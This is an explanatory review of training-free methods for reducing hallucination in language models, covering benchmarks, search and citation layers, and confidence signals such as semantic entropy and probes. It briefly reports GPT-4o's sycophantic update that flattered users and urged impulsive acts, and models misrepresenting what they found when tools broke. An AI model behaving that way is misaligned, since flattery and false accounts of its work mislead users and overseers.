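# Making Frozen Language Models More Truthful Without Training: Introspection and External Feedback

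## What it means to make a frozen model more truthful

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. Researchers call a fluent assertion a hallucination when it is false or unsupported by the available evidence. Developers can reduce such errors by training the model further, or they can leave the trained model unchanged and intervene while it answers, for instance by giving it search results or withholding answers that look doubtful. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works on correcting a model without retraining it and on the research behind such corrections.

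### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A selection rule then picks one token, either the most probable or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities. The system appends that token to the text and the computation runs again. This loop goes by the name of decoding. For a question q and an answer made of tokens a₁ to aₙ, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

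P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Each token's probability depends on the tokens already chosen, so an early mistake affects the rest of the answer. If the first words name the wrong person, choosing later words better may only produce a fluent sentence about that person.

The model computes the probabilities from the text through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every position in the text and computes a new list, drawing partly on earlier positions. These intermediate numbers, called activations, vary with the prompt. The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input, and only training changes them. A frozen model is one whose weights are kept fixed. An operator can still change its answers a great deal by altering the prompt, editing the activations, overriding the choice of token, or processing the finished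 text.

### Four standards for one answer

Suppose a document names Ortiz as head of an agency. Ortiz has since left and Chen now holds the post. A user supplies the document and asks who heads the agency today. (The case adapts one with which Huang opens.)

Suppose a model is given a document that names Ortiz as the head of an agency, but Chen has since taken over. If a user asks who heads the agency, "Ortiz" is faithful to the document but false. "Chen" is true, but the document does not support it. "I can't tell from this document" avoids both problems but gives the user very little. "Ortiz held the post when the document was written; I can't confirm who holds it now" is equally safe and more informative. Even a short answer can therefore satisfy one of truthfulness (asserting nothing false), faithfulness to a source and informativeness without satisfying the others. If the user instead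 asked "who heads the agency according to the document?", "Ortiz" would be right by all three standards. No method can improve all three at once without some decision about which source should prevail, and that decision has to be part of the task.

A model is calibrated if, across many answers, its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines this as P(answer is right | stated confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1. For example, 80% of the answers a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group. A model that gave 70% confidence to every answer and got 70% of them right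 would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help decide which answers to withhold. That requires higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, which the survey treats as a separate test, called selective prediction.

### Why an answer comes out false

*Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) sorts the causes of hallucination by the stage at which they arise: the training data, training, or answering. Someone working with a frozen model can change only the last of these, and so needs a different division into four cases, based on how the fact in question relates to what the weights already hold.

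The model may never have learned the fact, because it was absent from the training text or appeared there too rarely. In that case, the model cannot get the fact by rereading its own output.

The model may have learned the fact but fail to express it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this case from the first by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model, given the original passage up to a name or date, supplied that name or date more than half the time in at least one of two formats. They counted it as known only if the model also passed four ordinary questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model may answer that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which band played its first gig there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts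 but could not recall 25–33% of them without "thinking", the intermediate text that many models now generate before answering. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models encoded but did not directly know.

The gap is partly due to the definitions, since a fact counts as "encoded" after one success but as "known" only after four out of four. The facts also come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour as training text, so the near-complete encoding may not hold for a firm's internal records or an obscure statute. Still, *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) supports the gap with different evidence. It studied three small open models and fitted a simple classifier to their activations. The classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any of the scores computed from the models' token probabilities, by 40% in relative terms on average,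 though by 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. Calderon and colleagues suspect that such hidden knowledge is often recall that depends on context, which the right prompt could bring out. Sometimes models simply refuse to answer. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that newer models scored below their predecessors on factual questions, and attributes part of the drop to facts that the newer models probably hold but decline to state.

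In the third case, the model has learned a misconception that many people have written down. Huang points out that a model can repeat such an error consistently and confidently. Any method that treats agreement among repeated answers as a sign of truth will therefore tend to accept the error.

Finally, a fact the model learned correctly may have changed since training, as with Ortiz and Chen. The model can at most detect that the question concerns something that changes, and the new name has to come from an external source.

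A single wrong answer doesn't show which of these causes produced it, and benchmark accuracy doesn't separate them. The distinction matters because self-examination is most likely to help in the second case and fairly unlikely to help in the others.

### Where a method can act, and what it needs

Huang sorts methods by the object they alter on the way to an answer. The five places demand quite different access to the model.

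| Where the method acts | Example | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Put dated search results in the prompt | Text in, text out |
| Token scores | Favour words that become more probable when the document is present | Token probabilities |
| Activations | Add a fixed set of numbers at one layer | The model's internals |
| Finished claims | Check each statement in a draft and rewrite the unsupported ones | Text in, text out |
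| Decision to answer | Decline when repeated answers disagree | Usually text in, text out |

Customers of a commercial service who see only text can use the methods in the first, fourth and fifth rows. In practice, editing activations requires running the model oneself. A system may also intervene in several places, for example by searching first and then verifying its own draft.

Huang grades preparation separately from access, using four levels. A T0 method uses existing components directly. A T1 method estimates something, such as a threshold or an average, from calibration examples without fitting a predictor of its own. A T2 method fits an extra component, which can be a probe (a small classifier that reads activations), a controller or a retriever. A T3 method fine-tunes the model by updating its weights.

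People use "training-free" loosely across this scale. DoLa, a decoding method that compares an early layer's predictions with the last layer's, trains nothing, but its designers chose the range of layers using validation data, so Huang puts it at T1. Inference-time intervention adds fixed vectors to a frozen model's activations and can look just as light in use, but it first fits probes to decide where to add them, so it is T2. It is best to reserve the term for T0 and T1. Of the 44 core methods in Huang's review, 32 are at T0 and 12 at T1. Reproducing one of those 12 on a new model will probably require new calibration data.

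### How researchers score truthfulness

The best-known test is TruthfulQA, a 2021 set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. In its open form, the model writes an answer and a judge rates it separately for truth and informativeness, because a model that declined every question would get a perfect score for truth alone. The two ratings can move in opposite directions, so truthfulness may fall even when the combined score rises. In the multiple-choice forms, the model only has to rank the right option above the others.

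The multiple-choice forms have a serious flaw, which is that surface features of the answers often give away which one is correct. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) audited the 2025 revision, which pairs one correct with one incorrect answer for 790 questions. A simple classifier that saw only six surface features of each answer, including its length, hedging and number of negations, and never saw the question, identified the correct answer 68.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. Most of that advantage came from negation. Because the questions concern misconceptions, the true answer is often some form of "no, it doesn't", and Namjoo and colleagues grant that this pattern is partly legitimate. But a method that only pushed a model towards cautious negatives could still raise its score without making it more truthful. They released a pruned set of 476 pairs on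 which the surface features barely help. The problem is worse in other tests. In the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot hallucinations, the false answers average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3.

Short-answer tests avoid the problem by offering no options. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 brief questions with one checkable answer each, after older question sets had become too easy. Some of its reference answers were wrong and its topics were unbalanced, so *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) cut it to 1,000 cleaned questions. Models that decline to answer remain a difficulty. In Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, the research institute's own run of the test, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time when given only the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. In August 2026 Epoch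 AI began adding an instruction to guess, and the average rate of declining among the models it re-ran fell from 15% to under 1%. Scores under that instruction measure how much a model can recall, but give little indication of whether it would decline when it should.

Long answers need claim-by-claim scoring. FActScore splits a text into atomic facts, checks each against a knowledge source and reports the share that are supported. A model can raise that share by leaving out difficult facts, so the number of supported facts must be reported too. Scores also depend on how strictly answers are judged. FreshQA, a test of changing facts and false premises, has a relaxed mode that would accept the answer "Chen, since March" if the name were correct but the month invented. Its strict mode would reject that answer.

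All these scores depend on how a system handles questions it might get wrong. For example, suppose two systems get the same 100 questions. System A answers all of them and gets 70 right, while System B answers 60 and gets 54 right. Huang's formulas separate three quantities: coverage C, the share of questions answered; R_sel, the error rate among answers; and R_joint = C × R_sel, the error rate per question asked. The table also lists the scores each system would get on three published measures.

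| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 60% |
| Error among answers | 30% | 10% |
| Error per question asked | 30% | 6% |
| Correct answers per 100 questions | 70 | 54 |
| F1 score, as in SimpleQA Verified | 70 | 67.5 |
| Omniscience Index | 40 | 48 |
| Hallucination rate, as in AA-Omniscience | 100% | 13% |

B's error rate among the questions it answers is two-thirds lower than A's, but B gives the user 16 fewer correct answers. If B is A with a filter, the filter removed 24 wrong answers and 16 right ones. That is an improvement if a wrong answer does more than two-thirds as much harm as a right answer does good (16 ÷ 24). A scores higher on F1, which averages accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones, while B scores higher on the Omniscience Index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones at full weight.

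That index comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which tests models on 6,000 expert-level questions. The models have no tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. For *c* correct, *p* partly correct, *i* incorrect and *a* declined answers, the index is 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*), and the hallucination rate is *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*). At launch, the best of 36 models scored 4.8, and a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth with a score of 0.

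By late 2026 this was among the tests that still distinguished the strongest models. On the binary TruthfulQA, by contrast, current models approach the human baseline, as Namjoo and colleagues note. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents a suite on which the strongest models could also still improve, and it scores memory, search and faithfulness to a document separately. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% from memory and 73.2% with search, while OpenAI's o3 scored 74.8% with search but only 36.2% on faithfulness. In March 2026 a newsletter, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), listed GPT-5.2 as leader on faithfulness with 76% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as leader on memory and search with 79% and 86%.

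Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, dropped questions the models had mastered. At the start of November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with an index of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its index implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrong. Carbon's index and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% right and 5% wrong. The two models differ in much the same way as systems A and B.

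## The case for correcting a model after training

A developer whose model states falsehoods can train it again. Pan, Saxon and colleagues, in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, a survey from 2024, call correction during training the ideal, since it removes the flaw before anyone uses the model. They also give two reasons why it is often not an option. Outsiders cannot fine-tune the largest closed models, and the feedback that would reveal an error may not exist yet when training takes place. The argument for correcting later, while the model answers or just afterwards, has four premises:

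1. A check made at the time of answering can pick out some of the model's errors.
2. Some of those errors are repairable, either from what the model already holds or from evidence that someone can give it.
3. The repair does not spoil too many answers that were right.
4. Correcting answers is cheaper, quicker or more widely available than retraining the model.

Any one of these can fail while the others work. The check may miss a common misconception, while an error about a fact the model never learned may be easy to flag but impossible to correct without outside evidence. Pan and colleagues distinguish self-feedback from external feedback, which can expose errors that the model cannot recognise on its own. When no evidence is available, the system can still decline to answer, which removes the false answer but does not provide the correct one.

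An invented example shows why the third premise matters. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right. A check flags 60 of the 100 wrong answers and, by mistake, 90 of the 900 right ones. The model rewrites every flagged answer, which fixes half of the flagged wrong answers and spoils a sixth of the flagged right ones, so it gains 30 right answers and loses 15. At the same rates, a newer model that starts with 980 right answers would gain 6 and lose about 16. The procedure makes the newer model worse because it has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil.

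For a customer who cannot retrain the model, the first three premises are enough without the fourth. The argument also does not imply that anyone should correct answers instead of training, since a developer can do both.

### Practical reasons in favour

Si, Li and colleagues (2026) claim four advantages for training-free methods in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*. The first is efficiency, because the methods need little data and no gradient computation, the compute-intensive part of training. The second is accessibility, because prompting works on models whose internals the customer cannot see. The third is auditability, because an operator can log, version and withdraw each change. The fourth is responsiveness, because an operator can react to a new risk without waiting for a training run.

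These arguments rest mostly on how the methods work. Of the 27 papers that Si and colleagues surveyed, 22 aim at unsafe outputs or at jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. The advantages only partly carry over to truthfulness. An instruction to refuse a certain kind of request can take effect within minutes, but telling a model to be accurate does not give it the accurate answer, which someone or something still has to supply.

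Accessibility is the hardest of the four to dispute. Most companies that build on a commercial model reach it through an API, an interface for sending and receiving text, and some that could once retrain the model are losing that option. OpenAI announces in *Supervised fine-tuning* that it is winding down its fine-tuning platform. Under its published timetable, most new customers lost access in May 2026, and the remaining customers cannot start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. A customer who trained GPT-4.1 just before that deadline could normally use the result for little more than a week, because OpenAI shuts down GPT-4.1 and its fine-tuned versions on January 14. According to Tessl, a software vendor, Google and Amazon still offer managed fine-tuning, and anyone with the hardware can train an open model.

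Si and colleagues conclude that API customers can use only methods that work through the prompt. These methods include a second call in which the model checks its own draft. Microsoft's *Check Your Facts and Try Again* (2024) describes a fuller system, LLM-Augmenter, built around an unmodified ChatGPT. It retrieves evidence from the web or a database, adds it to the prompt and has ChatGPT generate a reply. A scoring function then tests whether the reply agrees with the evidence. If it does not, the system adds a message describing the problem and prompts ChatGPT again, repeating this until a reply passes.

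On about 1,000 customer-service examples, human raters judged the system's replies 32.3% more useful than those of ChatGPT alone. More useful replies aren't necessarily more truthful, though, and much of the gain may have come from the restaurant listings and other records the system retrieved, which ChatGPT alone seems to have lacked, rather than from the checking. The system also wasn't strictly training-free, because Microsoft trained a small network to choose between searching, asking and replying, although hand-written rules could have made that choice.

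Another reason to correct a model after training is that some facts change often. If a bank revises its mortgage rates every Monday, keeping them in a model's weights would require training, testing and releasing a new version each week, and the model might still give old rates. Putting the current rate sheet in the prompt is far simpler. Anthropic's *Search results* explains how a customer can pass in its own documents so that Claude cites them the way it cites web pages.

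Sometimes a fault has to be fixed the same day. On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and urged them towards impulsive acts, as OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Late on Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model. Willison (2025), a programmer, calls the prompt change a temporary fix, which seems fair, since it reduced the harm while the company switched models. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's output less than further training does. It trained GPT-5 directly against sycophancy, and the score on its sycophancy test fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's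 faster model.

Customers also want different rules. With Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a request can list the only sites Claude may search or the sites it must avoid. A hospital could restrict it to medical journals and a travel agency to airlines and embassies, while both use the same weights. Each customer's rule affects only that customer's answers, whereas a rule trained into a shared model would affect everyone's. Si and colleagues call this policy locality.

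Such rules are also easy to log and withdraw. OpenAI is retiring the feature that stored customers' prompts on its servers, and advises customers to move the prompts into their application code, where version control can record who changed which line and when. They can then undo a mistake by restoring the old line. An operator can also withdraw a retrained model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but loses whatever else the update improved.

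### What counts against it

Correcting an answer adds to its price. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches and also bills the results as input tokens, both in the conversation turn when the search runs and in later turns. It expects a question about a single fact to take one to three searches and a comparison to take ten or more. A million single-fact questions would cost $10,000 to $30,000 in search fees, plus the charge for tokens. In Anthropic's example, asking when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born takes one search and 6,039 input tokens.

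Training, by contrast, costs a lot up front but makes later answers cheaper. OpenAI's *Model optimization* notes that a fine-tuned model does not need examples in every request, and that a smaller model may be able to take over the task. At a high enough volume, correction may no longer be cheaper than training, though it may still be quicker.

The settings may also stop working when the model changes. Si and colleagues found that one method of editing activations helped on Llama 2 and Mistral but not, with the same settings, on Llama 3. Prompts probably transfer better between models, though OpenAI's guidance is not uniform. In one guide, OpenAI tells developers to treat GPT-5.5 as a new model family and start from a fresh baseline, while OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.5* recommends changing the model name first and then making only the smallest edits needed. For the GPT-6 family, OpenAI offers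 prompts that address behaviour it saw in GPT-6 Astra, and asks customers to evaluate them on whichever model they choose. Developers have to do this work often. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and shuts it down in the API sixteen months later, in December 2026.

However, this objection is a weak argument for fine-tuning. A prompt may still work on a new model, but fine-tuned weights cannot be carried over. The customer keeps only the training examples and has to pay for another training run, if the new model allows fine-tuning at all.

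A more serious worry is that whoever runs the model can remove the added layer. A developer using Claude through the API can leave out the search tool, or include it but write a system prompt that favours answering directly. Someone who downloads an open model starts without the layer. The layer can also fail unnoticed. When a search runs into an error, Anthropic's API still returns a success code and reports the error inside the response, where a carelessly written application may miss it.

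How a model responds when its tools fail depends on its training. OpenAI gave two models browsing tasks with broken tools and measured how often their responses misrepresented what the model had done or found. The rate was 61% for o3 and 11% for gpt-5-thinking, the slower and more deliberate of the main GPT-5 models, which OpenAI had trained to admit when it could not complete a task. An external layer could not have achieved the lower rate by searching harder, because the search tool was broken.

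Finally, the frozen model remains as prone to error as before. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of SimpleQA's short factual questions wrongly. New versions do not always do better. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports 49% wrong for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 and 52% for the October version. But training can reduce errors. OpenAI's o4-mini got 75% of the questions wrong, while its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 26% wrong. The share of right answers hardly changed, from 24% to 22%, so the newer model had mainly learned to decline. A filter on the older model might have achieved some of this if it could tell the model's doubtful answers from its good ones.

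The remaining tendency matters to a company that runs the same model offline or in a product without search enabled. It matters much less to someone who receives a right answer, whether that answer came from the weights or a web page.

### How far products already do this

Most users of the large consumer assistants now use a model with web search. ChatGPT has browsing on by default, as OpenAI noted in the GPT-5 system card, but many API queries do not use it, so the company trained GPT-5 both to browse well and to make fewer errors from memory. Similarly, Anthropic turns search on by default in Managed Agents, its service for running Claude as an agent, but developers who use the ordinary API have to add it. Models without search are therefore found mainly in other companies' products, whose users may not know whether the model can search.

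When the search tool is available, Claude decides from the prompt whether to search. Anthropic's servers run each query and return the results, and Claude can search several times before answering. Newer versions let Claude write and run code that filters the results to keep irrelevant pages out of the prompt. Citations are always on, and each includes the page's URL and title and up to 150 characters of the cited text.

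None of these steps compares the finished answer with its sources. A citation makes that comparison easier for readers, but they may not make it. OpenAI has an automatic checker, a model with web access that identifies factual errors in responses, but the GPT-5 card describes using it to measure error rates, not to filter answers. The checker agreed with human reviewers on 75% of the claims they both assessed. *Upgrading to GPT-5.5* lists verification and citation discipline among the needs that may call for changes to a customer's prompt. The documented products therefore provide search and citation but leave most of the checking of answers to the customer.

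In OpenAI's tests, gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors when it could search the web. On the biographies in FActScore, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* gives an error rate of 3.7% of claims, and its *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* gives 1.0%. On questions that ask for long answers, the rate fell from 1.1% to 0.7% for concepts and from 1.4% to 0.8% for particular objects. The judge, o3, also searched the web, so both models could have missed an error that is common online.

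Models still make major errors when they can search the web, and how often they do depends on the model. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that, with browsing on and prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, 22.0% of o3's responses and 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's contained at least one major error.

A model may never search for some of the facts it gets wrong. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude looks up current prices, recent events and people or organisations that may have changed, but answers directly when a question is about stable knowledge, such as established facts and basic science. This saves time and money, and is usually the right choice. But a model that has learned a popular misconception will probably treat it as an established fact and answer from memory, without checking a source that could correct it.

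## What a model can tell about its own errors

To correct its answers, a system first has to decide which ones are probably wrong, and the evidence that is easiest to get comes from the model itself. The system can read the token probabilities, ask the model how sure it is, compare several answers to the same question, or examine the activations. Researchers usually measure how well such a signal separates right answers from wrong ones with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. The AUROC doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

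### Token probabilities

The simplest signal is the probability of the whole answer, which the model computes anyway. This is the product of the token probabilities, so it falls as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.73 and a twenty-token answer has a probability of 0.12, although the longer answer may be no less reliable. Researchers often correct for this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, but acknowledged that the correction has little theoretical justification.

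Different wordings of the same answer cause more trouble. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" each take probability away from the other, so a model can look doubtful when it is unsure only of the phrasing. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this by listing the possible answers under letters, so that every answer was a single token. In that format their largest models, of up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, including TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions. But the format makes the task much easier because it shows the model the true answer, which a user's question rarely does. When the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell.

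Most of these models had only learned to predict text. Versions also trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated, but adjusting the temperature, a single number that sharpens or flattens all the probabilities, corrected much of this. Token probabilities from a modern assistant therefore probably need recalibrating before use.

### Asking whether an answer is true

For questions without listed options, Kadavath and colleagues first had the model write an answer. In a second prompt, they gave it the question and that answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They used the probability that the model gave to "True", written P(True), as the confidence score. This turns an open question into a choice between two options, a format in which the models were already well calibrated.

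The researchers tried P(True) on trivia, story completion, arithmetic, mathematical word problems and programming. It separated right answers from wrong ones, and improved with model size. It was well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples and less so without them, but the examples did little to improve this separation. Judging its own answers is difficult for a model because it tends to generate the answers its probabilities favour and then rates them using the same probabilities. Results improved considerably when the second prompt also listed many other answers the model had given to the question, which gave it alternatives to compare.

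Kadavath and colleagues also tried to predict, before the model answered, whether it would be correct. They trained an additional output to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. The estimates were good on the kinds of question used in training and generalized partly to other kinds, though they were poorly calibrated there. They also rose, as they should, when the prompt contained a relevant document.

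### Stated confidence in current models

P(True) requires access to token probabilities. A user who sees only text can instead ask the model for a percentage, and several tests from 2026 show how reliable that percentage is.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested current models on private multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. A model that always said 50% would score 0.25. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.103, and was if anything underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Two models beat the human tester. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

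*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports less favourable results from an audit of models that answer questions as agents. GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the audit's "clean" condition and mildly overconfident in the "buried" one. Sol's bigger problem was that it gave nearly every answer the same rating. An operator could correct its overconfidence by reading every 98 as an 82, but that would not help identify which answers were wrong. In the buried condition, Sol gave 123 answers a confidence of 60 or more, and 26 of those were wrong. Withholding all answers rated below 90 would have removed only 4 of the 26.

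Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked for forecasts on much harder material. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to prove or disprove, and gave each a probability of success. An audit removed 13, and the model then attempted the other 87. Its forecasts ranked them with an AUROC of 0.714. The model had already left out everything it rated below 50%, so it might have ranked an unselected set better. The result may not carry over to recalling facts, which is a different task from solving problems.

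*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used models to judge whether texts were faithful to their sources, and found that the verdicts of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed better with their stated confidence than those of earlier versions. This does not by itself show better calibration, because a verdict can agree with the model's stated confidence and still be wrong.

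### Agreement among repeated answers

Another approach is to sample several answers to the same question at random and compare them, ignoring the model's stated confidence. If the model has learned a fact, most of the answers should repeat it, whereas a made-up date will probably change from one answer to the next.

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) applies this idea to whole passages. The system generates a passage, generates several more from the same prompt, and checks how well they support each sentence of the first. It can compare the texts by overlapping words, by questions and answers, or by prompting a language model to judge. The test used 238 passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. SelfCheckGPT outperformed the alternatives, including some that use the model's token probabilities, for single sentences and for whole passages. The version that prompts a language model was clearly the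 best and also needed the most computation. Because the method rates whole sentences, it cannot identify which part of a partly true sentence is wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues developed the idea into a measure called semantic entropy, which counts disagreement about meaning and ignores disagreement about wording. It works in three steps:

1. Draw several answers to the question at random. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten.
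2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A language model decides this, in their case GPT-3.5.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

For a question x, an answer s and a group of answers c, the formulas are:

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over the answers s in c

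SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x), summed over the groups c

Where the operator can't see the probabilities, the share of answers in each group replaces P(c | x), and this simpler version performed about as well. Take a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, on which, as Farquhar and colleagues report, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Suppose that six of ten answers say G12C, three say G12D and one names something else. Then:

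SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with ten different meanings would have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, which is the maximum for ten answers, while ten with the same meaning would have an entropy of −1 × ln 1 = 0.

The main test covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real search queries and simple mathematics, with six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models had no documents to consult. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the signals scored as follows:

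| Signal | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | How ten answers divide by meaning | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model's rating of its answer, after examples and alternatives | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Probabilities of exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A probe on the model's last layer | 0.687 |

Even the best of these scores a wrong answer above a right one in about a fifth of random pairs. Their ranking may also have changed, because P(True) appeared to improve with model size and these models are now small and old.

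To test longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They extracted 150 claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. Semantic entropy over these answers detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether a claim was true. P(True) matched it only when the system rejected more than a fifth of the claims, starting with the most doubtful.

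The grouping step can go wrong. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Both were correct, but the method put them in separate groups because a year doesn't imply a day, and so it flagged the answer as doubtful.

### Why agreement cannot expose a shared misconception

Suppose a model has learned the false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. If all ten sampled answers repeat the claim, their semantic entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers about the capital of France. No threshold can separate the two cases, because semantic entropy depends only on how the answers are grouped by meaning, and each set forms a single group. More samples would not help, and a second model may not help much if it learned the same misconception from similar text.

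Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not address such errors. They designed it for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for almost the opposite, an error that recurs however one phrases the question, and calls an error that disappears under rephrasing a "semantic illusion". The distinction is useful because, if rewording the question removes an error, the model could already produce the right answer without new information.

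The share of errors that are stable depends on the model and on which errors are counted. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) sampled ten answers per question from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and all ten were identical for about 12% of its hallucinations. This figure probably underestimates how many errors an agreement check misses, since wrong answers can have the same meaning but different wording. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), over 68% of the errors that models made with high confidence persisted through ten further samples. When the models' average probability was at least 0.95, agreement between samples distinguished right answers from wrong ones hardly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B.

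The entropy of the final layer's distribution over possible tokens still partly distinguished such answers, scoring 0.686 and 0.732 on the same comparison. Even when one token has 95% of the probability, the way the rest is spread carries some information. The signal is modest and comes from two small models, but it shows that token probabilities can help detect errors that resampling misses.

Other signals based on uncertainty have a similar weakness to agreement. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) examined perplexity, entropy, a measure of surprise, and a check modelled on SelfCheckGPT. These signals separated answers that stayed the same across prompts from answers that changed better than they separated right answers from wrong ones. A developer who tests such a detector only on made-up details will overestimate how well it catches popular myths.

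### Probes on activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. To train one, the developer runs the model on questions with known answers, records the activations at some layer, and fits the classifier to them. When the model answers a new question, the probe needs one pass through the model and no repeated samples. The method requires access to the model's internals and a set of answers marked right or wrong.

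*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which probes predicted whether statements were true better than the probability of the text did. It also covers work that trained probes to estimate semantic entropy without repeated sampling. Gekhman and colleagues' classifier is also a probe.

Unlike agreement, a probe can in principle catch errors that a model makes consistently, because it learns from marks that come from outside the model and record those errors. How well this works for misconceptions is uncertain. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chi and colleagues that when a model hallucinates by retrieving a wrong association, its internal states look the same as they do for a correct answer. Probes also transfer poorly. In Farquhar and colleagues' test, the embedding regression did worse when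 it was trained on questions from a different dataset than the ones it had to judge.

### Does a model have privileged knowledge of its errors?

All these signals are introspection in the loose sense, because they use only the model's own outputs and states. Introspection in the strict sense requires information that an outside observer lacks. A probe can predict errors well without that information, just as anyone can guess that a model will probably be wrong about an obscure medieval bishop.

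Kadavath and colleagues recognized that P(IK) might reflect how hard a question is in general. They compared two models of similar ability trained on different text and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. The effect was small, and the predictors had to be trained.

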